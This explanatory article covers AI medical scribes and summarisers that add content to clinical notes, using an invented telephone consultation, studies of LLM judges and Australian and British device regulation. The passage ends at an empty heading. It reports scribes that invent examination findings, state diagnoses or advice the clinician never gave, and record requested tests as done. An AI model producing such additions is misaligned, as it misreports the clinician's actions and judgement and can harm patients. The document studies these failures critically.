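# When AI Scribes and Summarisers Add Content Nobody Asked For

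## What are scribes and summarisers asked to do, and what counts as an addition?

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Suppliers and health services also call it an ambient scribe, a digital scribe or ambient voice technology. Summarisers use similar language models to condense meetings, news articles and reports. Users expect both to report what is in the source, meaning the recording, transcript or document the system is given. Sometimes the output also includes a diagnosis that nobody mentioned or the result of an examination that nobody carried out.

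Hospitals have taken up scribes quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers from 2,203 American acute care hospitals and estimated that 73% used AI to document consultations in 2025. A hospital where a few doctors use a scribe counts the same in that figure as one where all of them do. Figures for individual doctors are less certain. In Britain, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, found that 40% of 598 general practitioners (family doctors) were using a scribe in September and October 2025, while *Ambient AI in primary care* reported 14% of 1,003 that August. A month's growth cannot plausibly explain the gap. One team recruited through a market research company and the other through a doctors' website, and differences in who chose to answer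 may account for much of it.

### How a scribe produces a note

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes, divides the process into five steps. A microphone captures the conversation. Speech recognition software transcribes the audio and labels who is speaking. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word in a text, writes a draft note from the transcript. The clinician reads, edits and approves the draft. The approved note then goes into the patient's health record.

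Mistakes can begin in the transcript. The same audio may fit more than one string of words, and according to *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, the software chooses between them using both the sound and statistical patterns in earlier data. It can also attribute words to the wrong speaker, so that a doctor's question is recorded as the patient's statement. O'Kane and colleagues report that systems often misrecognise or drop "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be the patient's whole answer. In an orthodontic test they describe, an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day came out as at least ten minutes.

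At the third step, the language model usually fills in a template. A common one is the SOAP note, made up of Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (what the clinician observed or measured), Assessment (what the clinician thinks is going on) and Plan. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, a study of clinicians' online discussions, includes the complaint that "being limited to SOAP feels restrictive". Some products let users change the template.

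An AI scribe may work from more than the conversation. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists extra context from the patient's health record as a possible input, and referral letters, clinical codes and suggested follow-up tasks as possible outputs. If a scribe has access to the health record, its source is the recording and the record together. A penicillin allergy may then appear in the note although nobody mentioned it that day, and a reviewer who has only the transcript would mistake it for an invention.

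*Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* compared transcripts with notes for four products in simulated consultations and found that, on average, 19.5% of transcript errors carried over into the notes. The language model evidently drops or corrects the rest. The note is therefore a new piece of writing, and it can be inaccurate even if the transcript is perfect.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes clinicians responsible for the accuracy of what enters the record and requires them to check the output every time. Once a clinician has signed off the summary, the guidance allows the organisation to delete the recording and the transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Once they are deleted, nobody can compare the note with what people said.

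### Transcribing, summarising and documenting

Transcribing needs the least judgement of the three tasks because the words that people spoke are the right answer. Evaluators can score a transcript by counting the words that the software replaced, dropped or inserted.

Two competent summaries of one conversation can differ a good deal, because the writer has to decide what matters and what to leave out. In research that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, only 35.8% of statements were consistent between different scribes' notes of the same consultation. Some of that disagreement must be error, but some comes from different decisions about what to include.

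Documenting a consultation takes still more judgement, since the next clinician will act on the note and its Assessment section should contain an opinion about what is wrong. Shafazand, Bowers and Jayaraman (2026), in *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education*, a viewpoint article with one affiliation to the scribe vendor Suki, argue that writing notes pushes trainee doctors to bring together the information they have gathered, form a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) and plan treatment. Much of this work is silent. A doctor may think of a likely condition within a minute, look at a rash without describing it, and say aloud only that some blood tests would be a good idea. Doctors who write their own notes use their memory to add what was not said aloud. A scribe that works only from the recording cannot do this, but its template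 still has a heading for the assessment.

How much of this a scribe should attempt depends on its mandate, which is what the user asked and permitted it to do with the source. An addition is content in the output that the source does not state and the user did not request. The same sentence can therefore be an addition under one mandate but not under another. Of the 216 current users who told Derksen and colleagues how they used scribes, 20 mentioned help with clinical decisions, such as identifying possible diagnoses. Those doctors went beyond the products' intended use, but a diagnosis a doctor asked for is not an addition.

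Some tasks require material from outside the source. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* is about plain-language documents that explain a cancer specialist panel's conclusions to patients. Patients need explanations that the specialists' document lacks. The paper therefore rejects error schemes that penalise every addition, because such schemes would underrate good output.

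### An invented telephone consultation

In this invented example, a patient rings a general practice and tells the doctor about a month of tiredness and a constant thirst that has them drinking water all day. The doctor thinks a blood test would be sensible and asks the patient to book one with the practice nurse. Nobody mentions diabetes or food, and the doctor does not examine the patient because they are speaking by phone. The scribe then drafts a five-line note.

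| Line | Part of the SOAP note | Draft note | The call |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subjective | One-month history of fatigue and polydipsia | The patient described tiredness and constant thirst |
| (b) | Assessment | Suspected type 2 diabetes | Nobody named a condition |
| (c) | Plan | Dietary advice given | Nobody discussed diet |
| (d) | Objective | Chest clear | No examination took place |
| (e) | Plan | Blood test done | The doctor asked the patient to book a blood test |

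Additions like line (d) occur in practice. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, found notes of telephone consultations that recorded the patient's history as physical examination findings.

Researchers have several schemes for sorting such lines. Hose, Handley and colleagues, in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, organised errors by the stage at which they occur, input or output. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, a study from the same research group, defined four classes of error in the output and applied them to two commercial scribes, which had listened to people reading out scripts of real consultations:

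- Omission: the note leaves out key information. One note on an ear examination did not give the side.
- Addition: the note contains inappropriate or irrelevant information. One had the patient taking a medicine for flare-ups, although the patient had not spoken of any recent ones.
- Wrong output: the content is incorrect. One note linked the contrast, a dye for medical scans, to the wrong test.
- Irrelevant or misplaced text: the content is correct but does not suit the clinical context. One note dwelt on steroid injections that had no bearing on the visit.

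Line (e) is wrong output. The call mentioned a blood test that was still to come, but the note records it as already done, so nobody might notice if the patient never books it. Lines (c) and (d) are additions. Line (a) is not an error, because "polydipsia" is the medical word for excessive thirst. Leaving the thirst out of the draft would have been an omission, and listing it under the Objective heading would have made it misplaced text.

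The scheme is less clear about line (b), because Biro defines an addition by whether the information is inappropriate or irrelevant. A reviewer who considers diabetes the obvious suspicion may see nothing inappropriate and count no error. Other schemes use different tests. *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction* sorted clinicians' comments into five categories, including "unsupported additions or hallucinations". That wording requires the reviewer to look for support in the source, so a sensible diagnosis that nobody voiced is easier to count as an addition.

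An addition is an inference if the source gives some reason to believe it, and a fabrication if the source gives none. Tiredness and thirst are common signs of diabetes, so (b) is an inference. They are not evidence that the doctor discussed food or listened to the patient's chest, so (c) and (d) are fabrications.

### Faithfulness and truth

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything in the output, whether or not the output is true. An output that repeats an error in the source is faithful but false. The invented patient's chest may well be clear, which would make line (d) true, but the line would still be unfaithful because the source doesn't support it.

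A note can also be faithful to the recording and still be false. NHS England gives the example of a clinician who says in a recorded conversation that a patient has a diagnosis that the patient does not have. The recording accurately captures the mistake, so a note that repeats it is faithful. Interpreter errors create the same problem. In the simulated consultations of *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into its notes and another carried 12. Checking those notes against the interpreter's words would not reveal the errors.

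The distinction is older than AI scribes. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to compare one-sentence machine summaries with the BBC news articles behind them. The paper uses "hallucination" for any part of a summary that the article does not support, and separates intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the article, from extrinsic ones, which add material that is not in the article and that a reader could not directly infer from it.

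One of their articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. A model's summary referred to "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentioned both Khan and the office but didn't say he had held it, so the error is intrinsic. Another model placed the election in 2016. This was correct, but it is extrinsic because the article never gave the year. The journalist's own summary also included the year. The same model renamed the candidate Zac Goldwin, which was extrinsic and false.

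Those models are long out of date, but the terms fit the invented note well. Line (e) is intrinsic, because it distorts something the doctor did say, while (c) and (d) are extrinsic. Line (a) is neither, because Maynez and colleagues did not count paraphrases as hallucinations. They also did not count anything a reader can infer from the document, which makes (b) hard to classify.

"Suspected type 2 diabetes" contains more than one claim, or checkable assertion. The first is that the doctor, who will sign the note, suspected something, which the request for a blood test makes likely. The second is that the doctor suspected diabetes. This is a fair guess from the symptoms, though tiredness has many other causes and the doctor may have had several in mind. The third is that the suspected diabetes was type 2. Nothing in the call distinguishes type 2 from type 1, so anyone who picks type 2 is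 relying on the general knowledge that it is far more common.

Whether (b) is an error depends on how much a summary may rely on that kind of knowledge, and Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers. They were willing to accept additions that are true and improve the summary, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise allowed that correct material from outside the source could improve summaries. Truth is easier to check in news than in a clinical note, however, because the annotators could look up an election on Wikipedia, while the doctor reviewing line (b) has to decide whether to sign it before the patient has had the blood test.

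## When is an inference a fair summary, and when does it exceed the task?

Researchers disagree about additions like line (b) of the invented note, "Suspected type 2 diabetes". Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) that a diagnosis like this is ordinary clinical reasoning, and that evaluators who count it as an error are applying the wrong rule. Vachhani and colleagues work for Augnito, which sells AI scribes, so their employer has an interest in a rule that counts fewer additions as errors.

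### The case for allowing inference

When doctors write a note, they translate the patient's everyday words into medical terms and draw conclusions from evidence that nobody spelled out. A checker that looks for a matching statement in the transcript will therefore flag good notes along with bad ones. Vachhani and colleagues also warn that developers who penalise every inference may get models whose notes match the transcript but leave out the clinical thinking.

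They sort the claims in a note into five tiers:

| Tier | Kind of claim | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct statement | The patient reports a headache and the note lists a headache | Supported |
| 2 | Paraphrase, or another name for the same drug | "Pain after every meal" becomes "postprandial pain"; Glucophage becomes metformin | Supported |
| 3 | Inference | Burning pain in the upper abdomen and antacid use become "likely" peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
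| 4 | Speculated overreach | The patient reports no family history and the note gives a family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
| 5 | Contradiction | The patient denies drinking and the note describes something as alcohol-related | Hallucinated |

Tier 4 covers content with no basis in the conversation, but its example contradicts the patient and would fit tier 5 better. The scheme has no tier for a weak inference, where the conversation gives some reason to believe a diagnosis but leaves other explanations open.

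Another scribe vendor does make that distinction. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* classes an inference as reasonable if other interpretations are very unlikely and most clinicians would confidently draw it from the transcript, and as questionable if other interpretations are also plausible. Abridge concedes that clinicians may disagree about particular cases, and it rates the severity of an unsupported claim separately. Its example of a reasonable inference is a note that mentions diabetes after a conversation about continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. Presumably the doctor and patient both already know about the diabetes, and the note only makes explicit what they took for granted, whereas a patient with new symptoms has no agreed diagnosis yet.

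To measure how much the rule matters, Vachhani and colleagues had a language model write a SOAP note for each of 100 anonymised transcripts from several specialties. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to check another model's output against the source, then assessed the notes under two sets of instructions. Under the literal instructions, the judge was to mark as hallucinated any claim that nobody had directly stated. Under the inference-aware instructions, it was to accept paraphrases and any "medically reasonable inference that a trained clinician would draw". In this second setup, the judge could also look up medical terms and drug names, and it compared each claim with facts from the whole consultation. It still had to flag contradictions, drugs and doses with no equivalent in the transcript, tests and procedures nobody had mentioned, and diagnoses that the symptoms did not suggest.

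On average, the literal judge flagged 35.2% of claims and the inference-aware judge flagged 9.1%. Human annotators flagged 10.4%. The paper concludes that the literal judge's instructions caused most of its flags.

Some of the flagged items were plainly fair summaries. The literal judge flagged "nausea without emesis" because nobody had used the word "emesis", which means vomiting. It flagged lisinopril because the patient had called the drug by a brand name, Zestril. Even the strict definition of hallucination that Maynez and colleagues used for news summaries would have allowed "nausea without emesis". Diagnoses were another common reason for flags, but the paper does not break the total down, so readers can't tell how much of the 26-point fall comes from accepting diagnoses and how much from accepting synonyms.

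### An ulcer nobody diagnosed

The paper prints one consultation in full. A man has had a burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks, mostly after eating and sometimes at night, and it rises into his chest. He has taken ibuprofen, which can damage the stomach lining, nearly every day for six months. His father had stomach problems, perhaps ulcers. The doctor finds some tenderness, stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug that reduces stomach acid and orders tests, including one for *H. pylori*, which the doctor describes as "a bacteria that can cause ulcers". When the patient asks whether it is serious, the doctor says they will need to do some tests.

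The Assessment in the model's note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" first and then acid reflux disease. The literal judge flagged both because the doctor had diagnosed neither. The inference-aware judge accepted both, citing the ibuprofen, symptoms, family history and *H. pylori* test as support for the ulcer.

It is sensible to suspect an ulcer here, and many doctors would have written "possible peptic ulcer", but the note is more definite. Even the example in the tier table includes the word "likely", which this Assessment lacks. The tests the doctor ordered could not confirm an ulcer, since a breath test detects the bacterium and doctors usually need to pass a camera into the stomach to see an ulcer. Under Abridge's guidelines, the diagnosis would probably be a questionable inference, because reflux or an inflamed stomach lining could cause the same symptoms.

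The paper's claim-by-claim breakdown omits other additions in the note. The note gives the man's age as 54, which is not in the transcript, and his smoking history as 15 pack-years (a pack-year is a pack of cigarettes a day for a year). The man said he had smoked for about fifteen years but not how much, so the figure is right only if he smoked a pack a day. The breakdown also lists two fabrications that both judges caught, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither is in the printed note. The example is therefore poor evidence that the looser rule still catches what models invent.

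Another set of instructions also allows reasonable inference but leads to the opposite verdict on a very similar case. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) print these instructions, which they give to a judge in their own evaluation work, in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. In one worked example, a patient has had chest pain for perhaps a year, and the doctor wants a heart tracing and probably a stress test. The note's Assessment is "Stable angina, awaiting workup". The instructions count this as an error because the tests are there to find out whether the patient has angina.

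### Do the premises hold?

Few clinicians would dispute that a note needs an assessment. *One note in three* counts it as a failure when a scribe drops a diagnosis the clinician stated, because the plan then has no documented reason. But this does not settle whether the model or the doctor should supply the assessment. The model could have written "epigastric pain, cause under investigation", which accurately describes how far the doctor had got, or left the heading for the doctor to complete.

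The next premise is that clinicians accept such inferences. The evidence for it in *Beyond Literal Summarization* is the annotators' figure of 10.4%. The paper does not give the number of annotators, their instructions or how often they agreed. In the acknowledgements, Vachhani and colleagues thank one doctor for manually verifying the notes. They attribute the small gap between the annotators and the inference-aware judge to normal variation among reviewers, but they did not measure that variation. The similar averages also do not show that the humans and the judge flagged the same claims.

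Clinicians have disagreed considerably about what counts as an error. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. In *One note in three*, a panel of AI reviewers rejected any suspected error it could defend, including as a reasonable inference. Two clinicians reviewed 13 of the rejected items between them and judged all of them to be genuine errors. This is weak evidence about inference specifically, because the panel had several grounds for rejection and the clinicians confirmed nearly every suspected error they saw.

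For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians who used Abridge's scribe at one Californian health system. One complained that the draft presented a diagnosis as confirmed unless they said aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it. Another wanted the software to "record what the clinician says" instead of "its own version". But some wanted more interpretation. A psychiatry participant called the drafted assessments "severely lacking" because psychiatric work involves inferring what patients mean. These clinicians seem to want a fuller assessment as long as the reasoning is their own.

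Clinicians' edits weakly support the same conclusion. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 sections of draft notes with the final versions. When clinicians reworded a passage, they added hedging words such as "possibly" in 4,803 sections where the replaced text had none, and removed all such words in 3,135. The most common single swap was from "likely" to "possibly". Most sections had no change in hedging, and word counts cannot show whether the clinician had said the diagnosis aloud.

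Even if every clinician agreed that an ulcer was a reasonable inference, the note could still contain an error. Asking what a trained clinician would infer tests whether the reasoning is sound, but people who read the signed note will also assume that this patient's own doctor did the reasoning.

### The case against

Readers take a signed assessment as the responsible clinician's conclusion. If the clinician never reached that conclusion, the note misrepresents the clinician's judgment, even if the patient turns out to have the disease. Medical coders, who turn notes into billing codes, already work under a similar rule. Glenn Krauss, who runs a documentation company, told the trade magazine For The Record that coders may not infer a diagnosis and must contact the physician, and he asked why software is allowed to infer one.

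Roth and Ayers (2026), in *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice*, make the case most fully. They distinguish three jobs a scribe does in a single note: organising what the patient said, inferring observations that nobody voiced, and generating diagnostic reasoning. The results look equally authoritative on the page. In one of their hypothetical cases, a patient describes mood swings and the scribe's assessment favours bipolar disorder. A psychiatrist who has known the patient for years might attribute the mood swings to drug use. The scribe's diagnosis is reasonable given the conversation, so it could pass the inference-aware test, but it is not what the psychiatrist thinks.

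Roth and Ayers also worry about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A doctor who reads the software's diagnosis before settling on one starts from the software's framing of the case. They base this concern on research into how people rely on automated advice, and acknowledge that nobody has tested it in AI-assisted psychiatric documentation. They also accept that a drafted assessment could raise a possibility the doctor had not prioritised.

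There is some experimental evidence about later readers, although those readers were language models. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, used one model to plant an unsupported diagnosis in hospital records, worded as an open possibility, and asked other models to summarise the patient's stay. With the main summarising model, the planted diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of summaries if it commonly accompanies the patient's main condition, and in 16.1% if it does not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, but it could still do harm. A clinician on the team reviewed a small sample and found seven clearly unsupported diagnoses that had carried over into the summaries, five of which seemed likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. Doctors may be more sceptical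 than models, but many will read summaries that models wrote.

One could reply that the clinician adopts the inference by signing. On this view, a doctor who reads "peptic ulcer disease", thinks it over and agrees has made the diagnosis, and it no longer matters who wrote the words. Doctors often adopt suggestions from colleagues and trainees in this way. Roth and Ayers accept that the signer carries full legal responsibility, but they distinguish a scribe from a trainee. A supervisor can ask a trainee how they reached a conclusion, whereas a scribe's answers about its draft are more generated text.

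The reply also depends on the doctor noticing the line. A doctor who skims past the ulcer and signs is responsible for a conclusion they never drew. This probably happens fairly often, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in notes. The doctor in the invented call may well come to suspect diabetes on reading line (b), and can then adopt that opinion by signing, but signing cannot make it true that they listened to the patient's chest, as "Chest clear" implies.

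### Is it supported, is it true, and whose judgement is it?

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether an inference is plausible with whether it belongs in the summary. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of using a scribe in a cardiology clinic, gives an example where the two differ. After a patient described their history of cancer treatment, the draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". The history may have given some support for that, and the patient's cancer specialist may well have wanted the treatment to continue. But the cardiologist had not given the advice, and it was outside their field.

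The table below applies the same questions to the invented note. The last two columns show the likely verdict under the inference-aware rule and under a stricter rule that allows only what the doctor concluded, observed or did.

| Line | Does the call support it? | Is it true? | Whose judgement or action is it? | Inference-aware rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fatigue and polydipsia | Yes | Probably | The patient's report, reworded | Accept | Accept |
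| (b) Suspected type 2 diabetes | Partly | Unknown | Perhaps the doctor's | Accept | Error unless the doctor confirms it |
| (c) Dietary advice given | No | No | Nobody's | Unclear | Error |
| (d) Chest clear | No | Unknown | Nobody's | Error | Error |
| (e) Blood test done | No, only requested | No | Nobody's yet | Error | Error |

The two rules give different results for line (b). *One note in three* argues that neither standard takes priority and that an error rate means little without the rule behind it. That is sensible advice for anyone comparing audits, but the doctor reviewing the draft needs to know that the software added the diabetes, because only the doctor can say whether they suspected it.

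Line (c) should be an easy case, but it isn't under the inference-aware rule. That rule accepts plans that follow clinical guidelines, and advice about food is standard care for type 2 diabetes. Once the judge has accepted the inferred diagnosis, it has a reason to accept the advice as well. The judge must flag additions such as tests and procedures that nobody mentioned, but advice is neither.

### Three harder cases

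The ulcer note describes the patient as "Alert, in no acute distress", although nobody in the consultation said so. The inference-aware rule allows the phrase if the patient's vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, are normal, but the transcript contains none. Fox and colleagues' instructions are stricter. They let a note expand "heart sounds clear" into "no murmurs, gallops, or rubs" because the doctor did report a normal finding. "No acute distress" is probably true, and it will usually do little harm because the doctor saw the man and can check the phrase against memory. Roth and Ayers describe how a similar phrase could matter. A patient with worsening depression is visibly slowed down but answers questions coherently, so the scribe infers "normal psychomotor activity" and then drafts a plan for outpatient care. Because the finding and the plan fit together, the note is more convincing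 and the mistake is harder to spot.

Recording a test as ordered when guidelines recommend it but nobody ordered it is a clearer error. Yet when the literal judge flagged an HbA1c order for a patient with classic symptoms of diabetes, Vachhani and colleagues counted it as a false alarm. This conflicts with their requirement that the judge flag any test nobody mentioned. "HbA1c ordered" states that the doctor ordered the test, which a guideline recommending it can't establish. If the doctor forgot, the note will hide the lapse, and the next clinician may wait for a result that never comes. The ulcer note's suggestion to consider a specialist referral if symptoms persist is milder because it records an intention rather than an action, but readers will still take the intention to be the doctor's.

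When a doctor only hints at a diagnosis, it is hard to decide how strongly to state it. Telling a patient that *H. pylori* can cause ulcers, while ordering a test for it, is good support for "possible ulcer" but poor support for "peptic ulcer disease". Even fairly strict reviewers allow some change in wording. In another worked example from Fox and colleagues, the doctor says that a sore knee "could be a strain or early arthritis", the note changes this to "likely", and the instructions treat the note as fair. The clinicians whom Zhou and colleagues studied most often changed "likely" in the other direction. A remark can also give the wrong impression of what the doctor is considering. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinician who, only because the patient keeps asking, writes that a cancer is unlikely to have come back. A model may infer that the clinician is actively considering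 a recurrence and list it among the possible diagnoses.

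## Who decides what a scribe may add?

Clinicians can argue about "Suspected type 2 diabetes" one note at a time, but regulators have to decide whether the scribe as a whole is a medical device. If it is, the manufacturer must meet legal requirements on safety and performance. Otherwise, the hospital or practice that buys the scribe has to do most of the checking.

Neither Australia nor Britain regulates a scribe that only writes up the consultation, and both regulate one that the manufacturer offers as a source of diagnoses. They seem to differ on a scribe that the manufacturer sells only as a summariser but that keeps adding diagnoses. The Australian regulator would probably call it a medical device, and the British one probably would not.

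### What Australia allows

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates medicines and medical devices in Australia. In its guidance on digital scribes, the TGA treats recording, transcribing and summarising as administrative tasks. A scribe that does only these things is not a medical device, provided it adds no clinical content or suggestions that the health professional did not explicitly state. A scribe is likely to be a medical device if it suggests diagnoses, treatments or investigations, ranks patients by urgency, or generates clinical assessments.

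The same function can fall on either side of the line, depending on what the scribe contributes:

| Function | Not a device | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a referral letter | Passes on what the practitioner has already said or documented | Adds suggestions about diagnosis or treatment |
| Medical coding | Assigns codes to information already documented | Draws diagnostic conclusions from the codes |
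| Summarising a patient's record | Organises the information without judging its clinical significance | Selects or interprets information to generate suggestions about diagnosis or treatment |
| "Insights" | Organises or passes on existing information | Generates diagnoses, tests, treatments or follow-up that the practitioner did not identify |

Line (a) of the invented note, "One-month history of fatigue and polydipsia", passes this test. Harradine's TGA slides, *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, include standardising the language among the basic edits a scribe may make. Line (b), "Suspected type 2 diabetes", fails because nobody in the call named a condition, even though many doctors would suspect diabetes. The TGA's example of an acceptable coding tool matches codes only to clinical terms mentioned explicitly in the conversation. Even inferring diabetes from metformin and HbA1c,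 which Abridge considers reasonable, would go further than that.

Fabrications are harder to classify under the test. "Chest clear" is clinical content that the doctor never stated, so a scribe that keeps adding such lines does more than administrative work. But the line doesn't suggest a diagnosis, a treatment or a test, and no manufacturer intends its product to invent examinations. Device law may therefore cover a scribe that adds a sensible diagnosis more readily than one that makes up a finding, even though reviewers who disagree about the diagnosis would all reject the finding.

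The guidance is also unclear about whose words count. In one passage the health professional must have stated the content, but in several examples it only needs to have come up during the consultation. If a patient says "I think I've got diabetes" and the doctor doesn't respond, listing diabetes in the Assessment would meet the second standard but not the first. A careful scribe would avoid the problem by recording the remark as the patient's suspicion.

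The guidance is less clear about selecting information. In the TGA's example of a scribe that may draft discharge letters without being a medical device, the product does not decide which parts of the patient's health record are relevant. But a useful letter omits most of a long record, so someone or something has to choose what to include. The table is more lenient, counting selection against a scribe only if the scribe uses the selected information to generate suggestions. A supplier whose product selects the relevant history for a letter could therefore reasonably conclude either that it is a medical device or that it is not.

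The TGA's most detailed example of a device is a scribe with an "insights" feature that suggests diagnoses, follow-up or treatments. Users can ask for insights with the summary, or regenerate the summary to include them, and the manufacturer mentions the feature in its sales or user material. The manufacturer also says the product only documents and summarises consultations, and includes a disclaimer that it offers no clinical suggestions, but the TGA concludes that the scribe is still a device.

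The user in this example asked for the diagnosis, so it is not an addition, but the request does not exempt the product from device law. The regulator is concerned with whether the software gives clinical opinions at all, and an opinion can be unsafe even when the doctor asked for it.

The TGA exempts software from registration if the software's only purpose is to give health professionals recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. The software must not replace clinical judgement or analyse information from another medical device, and it must display how it arrived at each recommendation. The supplier must notify the TGA and still meet its safety and performance requirements. A scribe that adds "Suspected type 2 diabetes" to a note without showing the doctor where the suggestion came from would not qualify.

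A scribe can also become a medical device through a software update. If a new feature gives it a therapeutic use, the developer must stop supplying it until it is on the register, remove the feature, or establish that the exemption applies. The TGA also asks health professionals to watch for such changes, which is a lot to expect of doctors whose scribes update automatically between clinic sessions.

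### From users' reports to enforcement

The TGA's interest in scribes came from a wider review of medical software in 2024. According to its *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025), users said that scribes "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options" beyond those the clinician had identified. The TGA took this as a sign that the products met the definition of a medical device, and that suppliers might be breaking the law by selling them without approval.

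The report gives no count to support the word "frequently", and it does not separate unrequested suggestions from those that users had requested through a feature like insights. It is good evidence that scribes on the market could produce their own diagnoses, but weaker evidence that they did so without being asked.

The review also exposed a disagreement about who should validate a system's output. Some developers held that this was up to the healthcare providers who choose to use the systems. The TGA pointed out that developers were also limiting access to information about the data used to train and test them. Without that information, a practice can compare individual notes with its own consultations, but it will struggle to predict which kinds of consultation the scribe handles badly.

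The TGA then reviewed scribes specifically, and Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports the results. The regulator identified around 100 suppliers, sent them a voluntary survey and received 40 responses, then concentrated on the 12 most widely used scribes. Eight had functions likely to make them devices, two were unlikely to be devices, and the TGA needed more information about the other two. It noted that many of the products had started as transcription and administrative tools, and that some suppliers may never have considered whether device rules applied.

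Eight out of twelve is a high proportion, but the twelve were market leaders, and smaller products may have fewer features. The TGA also classified functions rather than auditing notes, so a scribe with a clearly labelled diagnosis feature would count among the eight even if its ordinary notes never contained an unrequested diagnosis.

Enforcement had begun before those results came out. In August 2026 Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA's product quality division, told a conference that the review had "moved into compliance action". The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reported that the targets were organisations that had deployed a scribe "that's operated as a medical device" without seeking approval. Duffy said the review had found scope creep, AI that influenced clinicians' decisions, and a lack of controls for foreseeable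 risks. Some action could follow within twelve months, and the TGA did not plan new legislation.

The TGA already has broad powers. Harradine lists warning letters, injunctions, infringement notices, civil penalties and criminal prosecution, although the TGA intends to start with voluntary compliance and escalate if necessary. Many suppliers will probably remove or relabel a feature, which is cheaper than seeking approval. But removing a button is easier than stopping a language model from filling in an Assessment heading with a diagnosis that nobody gave.

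### How Britain changed its position

In April 2025 NHS England published guidance that brought many summarising tools under medical device law. Sinclair McAusland's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, explained that AI transcribers would be devices if they produced summaries that people used for a medical purpose. This was a wide category, because clinicians rely on earlier notes when they decide on care. That October, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) announced plans for a national list of suppliers and required those on it to hold class 1 device accreditation.

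The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, has since taken a narrower view of which scribes count as devices. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026, a scribe is not a device if its manufacturer intends it solely to transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to review. The same goes for drafting letters and for suggesting clinical codes that match terms from the conversation. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* dates the latest version of NHS England's guidance to the same day.

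Both positions are based on the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, but the test changed from how people used the summary to why the manufacturer makes the product. The MHRA explains the difference with the example of software that summarises a meeting between clinical experts. The summary may help someone make a clinical decision, but documenting the meeting is not in itself a medical purpose.

For most devices, the 2002 regulations define a product's intended purpose as the use the manufacturer intends according to the labelling, instructions and promotional material. Because the definition relies on what the manufacturer publishes, two products that work identically can have different legal status. In the MHRA's example, a scribe that only summarises consultations is not a device, but it becomes one if the manufacturer advertises it as a product that "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

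A manufacturer cannot avoid regulation just by choosing its words carefully. The MHRA also gives an example involving insights, and reaches the same conclusion as the TGA. It rejects general disclaimers such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. It also expects manufacturers to consider what a reasonable user would expect of the product from its design and presentation.

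The MHRA takes a different view of additions that the manufacturer did not plan. It recognises that a product based on generative AI may go beyond its intended purpose, with or without a prompt from the user, by including unintended outputs or hallucinated information. But it states that "user misuse and unintended outputs do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". A summariser that mistakenly adds diabetes to the invented note does not become a diagnostic product as a result.

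The MHRA still expects manufacturers to make their products behave consistently with the stated purpose. It calls hallucination a well-known hazard and wants manufacturers to reduce it through design before resorting to warnings. It is unclear how anyone would enforce this against the maker of a pure summariser. The MHRA's guidance does not generally create enforceable duties, and the agency says the document does not cover its approach to products that are not devices. The regulator's strongest powers apply only once the product is a device.

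### The physicians' objection

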